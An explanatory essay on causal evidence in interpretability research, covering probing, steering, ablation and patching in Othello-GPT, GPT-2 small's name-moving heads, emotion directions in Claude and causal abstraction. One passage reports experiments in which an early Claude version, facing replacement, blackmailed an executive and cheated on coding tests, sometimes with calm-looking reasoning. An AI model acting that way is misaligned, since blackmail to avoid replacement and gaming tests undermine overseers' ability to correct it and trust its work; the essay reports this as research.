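The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, each requiring stronger evidence than the one below. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to a model that refuses some requests.

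The lowest level is association, which means that activations h help to predict refusal, or in symbols that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). A successful probe shows this association, so refusal can be decoded from the layer probed. It doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, because something earlier in the network might affect both the activations and the refusal.

The middle level is intervention. It compares the ordinary refusal rate with p(refusal | do(h := h′)), where "do" means the experimenter sets the activations h to h′. Steering, ablation and patching are all interventions. They can show that an edit changes the refusal rate on the prompts tested, but not that the edited component is the only mechanism or that the edit will work on new kinds of prompt.

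The top level, the counterfactual, concerns a single case, such as whether a model that an attacker tricked into answering a harmful request would have refused if its activations had been different. Joshi and colleagues place necessity at this level. In their view, patching usually establishes only that a component is sufficient to shift the output, and showing that the component is necessary also requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed.

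Counterfactuals are easier to test in a neural network than in medicine, where nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it in identical circumstances. Researchers can repeat a run with the same prompt, weights and random choices, and change only P. This shows what that edit does in that run. The main obstacle is deciding what "without P" should mean, because the result depends on whether researchers let Q respond as usual or also hold it at 0.

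Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, for example when researchers described a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. They judged the strength of each claim partly by the verbs the paper used, and some of those verbs may only be conventional in the field, so the result is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

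An edit to the quantity should also produce the specific change in behaviour that the quantity's label predicts. *Representation in large language models* argues that a system uses an internal state as a representation when its behaviour depends on the state in a way that fits the state's content. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto isn't using the map as a representation, because they don't rely on its information about streets.

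### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs on the board, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, with no boards or rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

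Small neural-network probes could read each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20% with these labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, and their linear probes had error rates as low as 0.4%.

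Some of that accuracy requires no knowledge of which discs have flipped, because the list of moves shows which squares are occupied and who played there. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probes with a board on which discs never change colour, and concluded that the case for a world model is strongest when the probes read squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty".

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its information about the board by changing its activations partway through a game until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, counting the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary steering, adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at each layer.

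| Edit | Errors per board without the edit | Errors per board with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, using the neural-network probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can produce | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour, by steering | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, by steering | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's colour after move 30, by steering | 1.988 | 0.112 |

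Each wrong move in the top N takes the place of a right one, so it counts as two errors. A fall from 2.68 to 0.12 errors per board therefore means that wrong moves fell from 134 to about 6 per 100 boards. The impossible boards are especially good evidence, because no sequence of legal moves in the training data could have led to them.

When an edit works, the network starts predicting newly legal moves and drops those that are no longer legal. The new predictions show that the edited reading is sufficient to produce them, given the rest of the run. The dropped predictions come closer to showing necessity, since the network stops predicting a move once the reading that made it legal changes. Li and colleagues also edited squares one at a time to see which of them affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal.

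But turning "mine" into "yours" replaces a reading with a contrary one instead of only removing it, and the contrary reading might overrule another route to the same prediction. Nanda and colleagues found signs of such a route. They compared the earliest layer at which their probe had all 64 squares right with the earliest at which all the predicted moves were legal. From about move 30 onwards, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. This was still true when they required the probe to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

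Editing the board after move 30 still changed the predictions (last row of the table), although a simpler rule may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. The board reading can apparently control late moves even when the network could predict them without it. However, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which compared the scores for all moves, found that edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in games. It suggests that late predictions may rely only on surface statistics.

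Ablation tests more directly whether a quantity is needed. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to patterns such as an empty square followed diagonally by one of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. For each square, they set the neurons for one such pattern to zero. They compared the effect in positions where that pattern made a move to that square legal with the effect in positions where a different pattern did.

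For the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions with the ablated pattern, and in 8% of the others. The neurons therefore help do what their description suggests. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the positions with the pattern, and Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they haven't found. Their experiment shows that the neurons influence the move's probability, but falls well short of showing that the predictions need them.

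Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned similar features of the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, recovered the separate directions for each square from a more compact structure that combines a vector for the square with a vector for the colour. Successful steering along a square's direction therefore doesn't show that the network represents each square separately.

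The training data matter too. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) recount a finding that a version of the network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. This version also produces mostly invalid games if even a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. Cao and colleagues themselves found that probes on the network trained on random games can tell legal moves from illegal ones, but they left testing whether editing activations would make the network break a rule to future work.

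### Steering Claude's emotion directions

Othello has exact rules, so researchers can work out which moves are legal on an edited board, but they can predict the effects of an emotion only loosely. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic computed directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 1,200 short stories for each. To reduce the influence of unrelated content, they then removed from these directions the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. In one check, they changed only the number in a prompt where a user reports having taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" reading went up and the "calm" reading went down.

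The researchers then tested whether these readings were related to the model's preferences. They asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Across the activities, the score had a correlation of 0.71 with the "blissful" reading and −0.74 with the "hostile" reading.

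These correlations are evidence at Pearl's lowest level. To reach the next level, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model while it processed the descriptions of 32 of the activities and left the other 32 alone. They used a strength of 0.5, which means the vector they added was half as long as a typical activation at that layer. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

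In a test of 35 directions, the more strongly a direction's reading had correlated with preference, the more steering along it shifted preference. The correlation between the two was 0.85. But an accurate reading doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Emneby, Yocum and Allen recovered belief states almost perfectly with a probe, but steering along the probe's directions hardly changed the output.

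However, the 35 results are not independent. The largest component of variation among the emotion directions runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant and accounts for 26% of the variation. If only this component affected preferences, each direction would correlate with preference, and shift it, according to how much pleasantness it contained. The correlation across directions would then be high even though nothing specific to bliss or hostility had any effect. The steering may also have changed how the model interpreted the descriptions, so that a dull activity seemed pleasant.

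Anthropic's summary of the study describes two further experiments. In one, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised this rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. In the other experiment, the model faced programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. It cheated more often when steered with "desperate" and less often when steered with "calm". Some of the model's reasoning under "desperate" steering was composed and methodical, so a person reading it might have noticed nothing unusual.

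A direction's effect can also depend on how much of it the researchers add. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail. With a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with.

### Does blackmail need the "desperate" direction?

The steering results show that adding "desperate" is enough to make blackmail more common in these scenarios, but not that the original 22% blackmail rate depended on it. The model might, for example, have blackmailed the executive because blackmail seemed to fit the story, and extra desperation could still have raised the rate.

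Steering with "calm" reduces blackmail, but it isn't equivalent to removing "desperate". Suppose "desperate" is (1, 0) and "calm" is (−0.6, 0.8). Adding 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) to an activation of (3, 4) gives (1.8, 5.6). The "desperate" reading falls from 3 to 1.8, but the second number also rises from 4 to 5.6. Either change might have prevented the blackmail, so the result doesn't show that "desperate" caused it.

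To test whether blackmail requires the "desperate" direction, researchers could ablate it in the unsteered scenarios by setting its reading to zero or to its average on ordinary text. If the blackmail rate fell from 22% to nearly zero, and ablating other directions did not have this effect, the direction would be necessary for blackmail under those conditions. If the rate fell to 15%, the direction would contribute to blackmail but not be necessary for it. If the rate stayed at 22%, steering with "desperate" could still be a good way to cause blackmail, but the model would not have been relying on the direction in the unsteered scenarios, unless something else took over when it was removed.

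### Activations outside their normal range

Steering can also change behaviour simply by disturbing the model. If the first number in h normally lies between 0 and 5, adding 20 to it creates an activation that later layers have never processed. Strange output would then be weak evidence of what v represents. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length. If random vectors raise the blackmail rate as much as the "desperate" vector does, the label "desperate" doesn't help explain the increase.

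*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) recommends several other checks. Researchers can use replacement values that occur naturally, as patching does, although two ordinary values, such as 7 and 4, may be an abnormal combination. They can measure whether the edit also affects unrelated abilities. They can also make a null edit, which puts the activation through the editing procedure without changing the quantity.

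Null edits are particularly useful with sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions. If researchers replace the original activation with an edited approximation, they also discard whatever the approximation missed. A null edit shows how much of the change in behaviour comes from that loss. They can avoid the loss by adding only the difference between the edited and unedited approximations to the original activation.

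General disturbance is a poor explanation of the Othello results, because it would not make the network predict exactly the moves that are legal on an edited board. It doesn't explain the preference results well either, since directions added at the same strength had opposite effects. The blackmail results are less specific, because adding "desperate", adding a moderate amount of "anger" and reducing "nervous" all increased blackmail. It would be useful to know how often adding a random direction does the same.

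### A pathway that is dormant in normal use

An edit can mislead even if it is of ordinary size and has exactly the predicted effect. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described how patching along a direction can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that such a direction combines a part that tracks the concept but has no effect on the output with a part that can affect the output but is normally inactive.

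For example, suppose a version of the painkiller model has an activation (a, b). The number a is 1 when the dose is over the limit and 0 otherwise, but no later stage uses it. The number b is 0 on every question, but the last stage would print a warning if b exceeded 0.4. All the actual warnings come from Q.

The activation is (1, 0) for a 6-gram dose and (0, 0) for a 2-gram dose. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the readings are 0.6 and 0, so a probe using this direction separates the two doses perfectly. Patching the 6-gram reading into the 2-gram run gives

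(0, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)

Since *b* is now above 0.4, the model prints a warning. The direction passes both a probing test and a sufficiency test, but the model doesn't use it to produce its ordinary warnings. The patch turned a difference in *a* into a change in *b*, which never happens in normal use.

Two further experiments would show this. Patching a alone gives (1, 0) and no warning, and patching b alone changes nothing, because b is 0 in both runs. Patching the 2-gram reading into the 6-gram run gives (0.64, −0.48), but the warning stays because Q still produces it, so the direction fails the test of necessity.

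In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and acceptable. They attributed the illusions reported in practice to how the directions had been trained and evaluated. The painkiller example shows only that such a pathway is possible. Testing whether a particular result depends on one requires patching the parts of the direction separately. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly count a predicted effect from a targeted edit as moderate evidence for a mechanism, and require tests of alternative pathways before calling the evidence stronger.

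## When removal changes little because something else takes over

In the painkiller model, removing P or Q alone loses no warnings, because the other still triggers them, but removing both loses all 100. A researcher who tested the components only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the warnings depend on neither.

Necessity therefore has to apply to sets of components as well as to single ones. A set is necessary for a behaviour if removing all its members at once stops the behaviour under the stated conditions. The whole network always meets this definition, so the informative sets are those in which every member must be removed to stop the behaviour. P and Q form such a set, because putting either one back restores the warnings.

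Let δ(A) be the performance lost by removing A, and δ(A,B) the performance lost by removing A and B together. The interaction term is

δ(A,B) − δ(A) − δ(B)

For P and Q, the term is 100 − 0 − 0 = 100. A positive term means that removing both components causes a greater loss than the sum of the separate losses, as happens when each can make up for the absence of the other. If the last stage warned only when P and Q both output 1, removing either one would lose every warning, and the term would be 100 − 100 − 100 = −100. A term of zero means that the loss from removing both equals the sum of the separate losses.

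### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers distinguish two ways an effect can survive the loss of a cause: overdetermination and pre-emption. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the distinction to neural networks, using a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same moment, the breakage is overdetermined, because two sufficient causes act together. If Suzy's rock hits first, her throw pre-empts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle had she missed. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so it fails Lewis's condition that the effect would not occur without the cause. Yet it would be odd to say that her rock played no part in the breakage. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that, in standard usage, overdetermining causes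 contribute to an effect without being necessary for it.

P and Q overdetermine the warnings. To turn Q into a backup, suppose that it outputs 1 only when the dose is over the limit and P outputs 0. On ordinary questions Q is then always 0, and it takes over only if P fails. Removing components gives the same results in both versions, but a fourth experiment tells them apart:

| Experiment on the 100 questions over the limit | Warnings lost if P and Q are both active | Warnings lost if Q is a backup |
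|---|---|---|
| Remove P | 0 | 0 |
| Remove Q | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both | 100 | 100 |
| Remove P and freeze Q at its ordinary value | 0 | 100 |

In the last row, freezing stops Q from responding to the loss of P. The warnings then stay if Q was already 1 and disappear if it was 0.

Mueller classifies the backups known in language models as cases of pre-emption, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that push the output the same way usually each add something measurable. Mueller also expects ordinary ablation to find the cause that acts first and miss only the backup. But ablation misses both when the backup makes up for the whole loss, as Q does.

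### How GPT-2 small picks the name

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it gives "Mary" a higher score than "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to steer later heads' attention away from "John". Three name-moving heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Two other heads counteract them by lowering the score of the name they attend to.

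When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that directly affect the output, found new ones, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like the original name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the effect of removing each group. On their prompts, the right name outscored the wrong one by an average margin of 2.57. The last column below is Barez and colleagues' necessity score, the share of the margin that the joint removal eliminates.

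| Heads removed | Losses from removing each head alone, added up | Loss from removing them together | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.51 |

Removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the single-head losses predict. With the name movers as A and the backups as B, the interaction term is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. For random sets of the same size, the combined loss is roughly the sum of the single-head losses. But even the 11 heads together are not necessary for the behaviour, because without them the model keeps about half the margin and still prefers the right name on 71% of prompts.

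The eight backups explain only part of why removing the name movers does so little. Gong and colleagues calculated how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin. In the intact model, the name movers add 2.52, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Without the name movers, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads 0.39, which are increases of 1.11 and 1.16. The documented backups therefore supply only about half of the compensation. Some of the rest probably comes from heads that normally lower the score of the right name and do so less when the name movers are gone. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) cites earlier work that explains part of the compensation on this task in this way.

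### Finding a backup by removing the primary heads first

Gong and colleagues' method starts from a set S of components that the researcher already knows about, here the three name movers. It then scores every other head u:

score(u) = size of the change from removing u when S is absent − size of the change from removing u when S is present

The size of a change depends on the whole probability distribution over the next token, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model gives high probability, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer. In the painkiller model with Q as a backup, S contains only P. Removing Q eliminates 100 warnings when P is absent and none when P is present, so Q scores 100.

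When performance is a single number, this score is the interaction term. The loss from removing u after S is δ(S,u) − δ(S), and subtracting δ(u) gives δ(S,u) − δ(S) − δ(u). Removing all of S at once therefore captures every interaction between u and the members of S, including those that involve three or more heads. The method needs only two tests per head, one with S present and one with S removed.

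Gong and colleagues also prove that some measurements on the intact model can't tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A simplified version of their example has the output

q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 if S is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1. A second component also has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. The two components then have the same activation, removing either does nothing, and slightly changing either does nothing. Any score calculated from these three measurements must rank them equally. Once q is 0, the output equals b, so removing the backup lowers it from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant component still has no effect.

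The proof assumes that the backup is perfectly dormant and that components are measured one at a time. GPT-2's backups add 0.57 to the margin in normal use, so they are not perfectly dormant. Measurements that relate components to one another can also reveal backups. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model follows that of the name movers separated the backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name gave an AUROC of 0.96.

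Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.758 for measuring effects only after the removal and 0.665 for the best standard method that ranks heads by their estimated effect in the intact model. Despite its high score, conditional co-ablation still made room for error at the top of its ranking, where only four of the first eight heads were documented backups.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method finds the backups only because removing any three heads disturbs the model. They searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, size of the change in output, and depth in the network. When they removed these trios instead of the name movers, the AUROC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The method's success therefore depends on which heads the researcher removes, not only on how much damage the removal does.

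Testing the new method against the backups that Wang and colleagues identified could also be circular, because both find backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to pick out five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but normally add little to the margin. The new method recovered these with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time.

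The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The score correlated positively with how much each head compensated in 11 of 12 tests on GPT-2 small, which covered four groups of heads, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, the researchers removed four heads that help to continue repeated sequences, then removed the ten highest-scoring of the remaining heads. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. However, removing heads chosen by a method that estimates effects from the intact model did slightly more damage on average, at 6.9 times the damage from random heads, compared with 6.7 times for heads chosen by the score. Those results don't show that finding the important heads required removing others first.

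### Compensation without a backup

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they removed an attention layer on factual prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late perceptron blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

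Rushing and Nanda then tested several families of models on ordinary text, removing one head at a time. Compensation was widespread but partial, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Some of this compensation is a by-product of normalisation, the step in which a model divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Suppose the contributions to a token's score add up to 10, one head supplies 1 of the 10, and the model divides by 5 to get a score of 2. Without the head, the sum is 9, and dividing by 5 would give 1.8. But removing the head usually also shortens the vector, which lowers the divisor. If the divisor falls to 4.75, the score is about 1.89, so the model recovers nearly half of the loss even though no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate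 very roughly that normalisation accounts for up to 30% of the compensation.

But it doesn't explain GPT-2's backups. When Gong and colleagues kept the divisors at their original values, the backups' effects still grew about 80% as much, and the method's AUROC rose to 0.983.

Removing a component can also change little because a later component was cancelling much of its effect. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that in five of seven model families, each layer's addition tends to point partly against the previous layer's. When they enlarged a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they shrank it, the opposition weakened. They didn't find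 this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the name-moving results, but it could make removing a layer look harmless in newer models even when no other component takes over that layer's role.

### Needed by which model?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component whose loss the model fully repairs is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The answer depends on what the other components may do after the removal. For the name movers, Gong and colleagues' measurements give three different losses, out of a margin of 2.57:

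| What may respond when the name movers are removed | Loss of margin |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.28 |
| Everything except the eight backups | 0.85 |
| Nothing, including normalisation | 2.52 |

The middle figure comes from an experiment in which the researchers removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. The last figure is the name movers' direct contribution.

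The first figure is the relevant one for an engineer who wants to stop the behaviour by removing the name movers. Removing them doesn't stop it, because the model then produces it by other means. The second figure is a better guide to what the name movers do in an ordinary run, because it comes from a test that keeps the documented backups from doing work they don't normally do. By that measure, the name movers contribute three times as much as simple removal suggests, but still only a third of the margin.

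The third figure overstates their role. In the example of the component that adds 1 and the later one that subtracts 0.7, removing the first while freezing everything else would leave the subtraction in place. The score would therefore fall by 1, although the first component raised it by only 0.3 overall. The second figure is also imperfect because some of the other 133 heads may be undocumented backups, and freezing puts the model in a state that no ordinary input produces.

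So the name movers help to produce the answer when the model runs normally, but the answer would depend entirely on them only if the model could not compensate. Similarly, the actual model needs at least one of P and Q, but in their original form, where both are active, even freezing doesn't make either one necessary. Holding Q at 0 makes P necessary, but only in what is effectively a model without Q.

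A component can also be a backup on some inputs and not on others. Rushing and Nanda point out that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes move names on more varied text, even with nothing removed. They suggest that the name movers, which tend to come earlier in the network, usually move the name first and cancel the signal that would activate the backups. A researcher who tested only sentences about Mary and John could delete the backups with little effect, then find that the model did worse on other text.

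## Whether the evidence singles out one account

Even if a quantity improves forecasts and changing it changes the behaviour, a rival account can pass the same tests. Suppose one researcher thinks the painkiller model's warnings come from component P, and another thinks they come from component Q. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking that it still gives the model's usual answers. Both accounts pass this test, and preferring the smaller circuit doesn't decide between them because each circuit has one component.

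*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses a system with this structure and shows that experiments on single components can identify the correct account. If the circuit were P alone, setting Q to 1 on a safe dose would do nothing, but in the model it produces a warning. Setting P to 1 rules out the account with Q alone in the same way. Only the account with both components predicts every result. In other networks, several accounts fit the results of even much stricter experiments.

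### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm with named variables describes a network. The researcher matches each variable to part of the network's activations. The algorithm describes the network if changing a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the matching activations affects the network's output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory formally and shows that steering, ablation and patching fit into it.

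The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies a variable's value from a run on one input into a run on another. In a network, this means patching the activations thought to hold the variable. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum S, then adds the third. On the input (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and the output is 9. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. Copying S from the second run into the first gives 9 + 5 = 14. If patching the activations thought to hold S makes the network output 14, that is evidence for the hypothesis.

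A rival algorithm might add the last two numbers first. Its partial sum would be 8 on the first input and 11 on the second, so copying the 11 into the first run would give 1 + 11 = 12. Under the other hypothesis, the same patch would give 14, so the result can distinguish the two hypotheses about those particular activations.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A network can add perfectly and still score badly if it uses a different algorithm to add.

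Variables seldom line up with single neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers, then convert the list back into activations. The choice of map matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, agreement under matching interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

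Suppose the adding network has a middle layer that copies the inputs a, b and c, and a last layer that adds all three at once. One map rewrites the middle layer as (a + b, a − b, c). For the input (1, 3, 5), this gives (4, −2, 5). Replacing the 4 with the 9 from the other run and converting back gives activations of (3.5, 5.5, 5), which add up to 14. Another map rewrites the layer as (b + c, b − c, a), which gives (8, −2, 1). Replacing the 8 with the 11 from the other run and converting back gives activations of (1, 4.5, 6.5), which add up to 12. Both algorithms score 100%, each under its own map, although the network never computes either partial sum.

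### Any network, any algorithm

These two maps use only addition and subtraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map may be as complex as one likes. They make five assumptions:

1. One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with strings of text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
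3. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the activations produces that output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task that the algorithm solves.

Under certain assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the network's task, there is provably some map that makes the network match the algorithm on every interchange intervention. A perfect score under an unrestricted map therefore doesn't favour one of these algorithms over another.

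The map can work like a lookup table. By the second assumption, the activations determine which input the network received. The map can therefore assign to the activations for (1, 3, 5) whatever values the algorithm would compute, such as S = 4. After a swap, the list combines numbers from two different runs. If no ordinary input produces that combination, the map's designer can choose which activations it converts back into. By the third assumption, some activations make the network output 14, so the designer chooses those. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the answer that the map selects.

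The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They also gave a small trained network 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. But they concede that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and that the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

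Their experiments tested whether people can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of items and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. The obvious algorithm makes the two comparisons and then compares the results. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the score for this algorithm fell sharply in the third layer. That would suggest that the network keeps the two comparisons in its earlier layers. With non-linear maps, which were themselves neural networks, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights.

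The second task was the "Mary and John" task that GPT-2 small performs. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learn the task, but non-linear maps could still align them with the algorithm. The alignment score was 100% for models of every size with random weights.

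These models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They also show that the map can learn the task by itself and make a network that can't do the task appear to do it, which is more troubling for the method.

Flexible maps don't always succeed. A third algorithm for the matching task, which stores a copy of the first item, scored about 50% under every map, no better than guessing. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but the trained map could fit this algorithm only when there were 1,000 examples to memorise.

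### How many accounts fit one small network

Complex maps are not the only source of rival accounts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many without using such maps, in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two input bits was 1.

Researchers removed every possible combination of neurons and connections from a network and ran what was left each time as a separate network. Of these smaller networks, or circuits, 85 still gave the right answer every time. The researchers then tried to interpret each of the 85 by assigning every neuron a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

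One circuit can have so many interpretations because continuous activations can be mapped to discrete logical values in different ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both bits are 0, 0.4 or 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count everything above 0.3 as "true", the neuron computes "at least one bit is 1". If we raise the threshold to 0.7, it computes "both bits are 1". Either interpretation is acceptable as long as later neurons can also be interpreted consistently.

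Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms and looked for ways to match them to the network. One algorithm checks that at least one of the two bits is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first bit is 1 or only the second is. The researchers found 159 matches with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

The figure of 45,543 overstates the disagreement, because it counts two circuits that differ by a single connection as different accounts. The perfect scores for both algorithms are a more serious problem for singling out one account, because the algorithms compute different intermediate quantities. Only one of them requires the network to represent "both bits are 1".

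When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. But the numbers fell when a single network was trained on up to four tasks at once, which left it less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so we can't extrapolate these counts to them.

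### Rival circuits in language models

More direct evidence comes from GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits that each rank the right name above the alternative on every prompt when all other connections are set to zero. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they share only 96. Removing either circuit reduces the network's accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance. By these tests, each circuit is both sufficient and necessary. The researchers found the second circuit by penalising overlap with the first, and repeated the process until they had 20. The set of connections common to all the circuits shrank as they found more.

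Chen and colleagues distinguish these circuits from backups because they think the intact model supports the task in several ways at once. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that many circuits pass the tests. Setting about 96% of the connections to zero severely damages the model, and the search picks connections because they work in that damaged state. The intact model may not use them in the same way.

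Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, similarly found that separate sets of individual neurons can each change a model's answer in the same way. The study used two-step riddles, such as naming the villain in the film whose hero is Simba. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question about the hero usually made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the riddles where replacing all 12 activations changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one small model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

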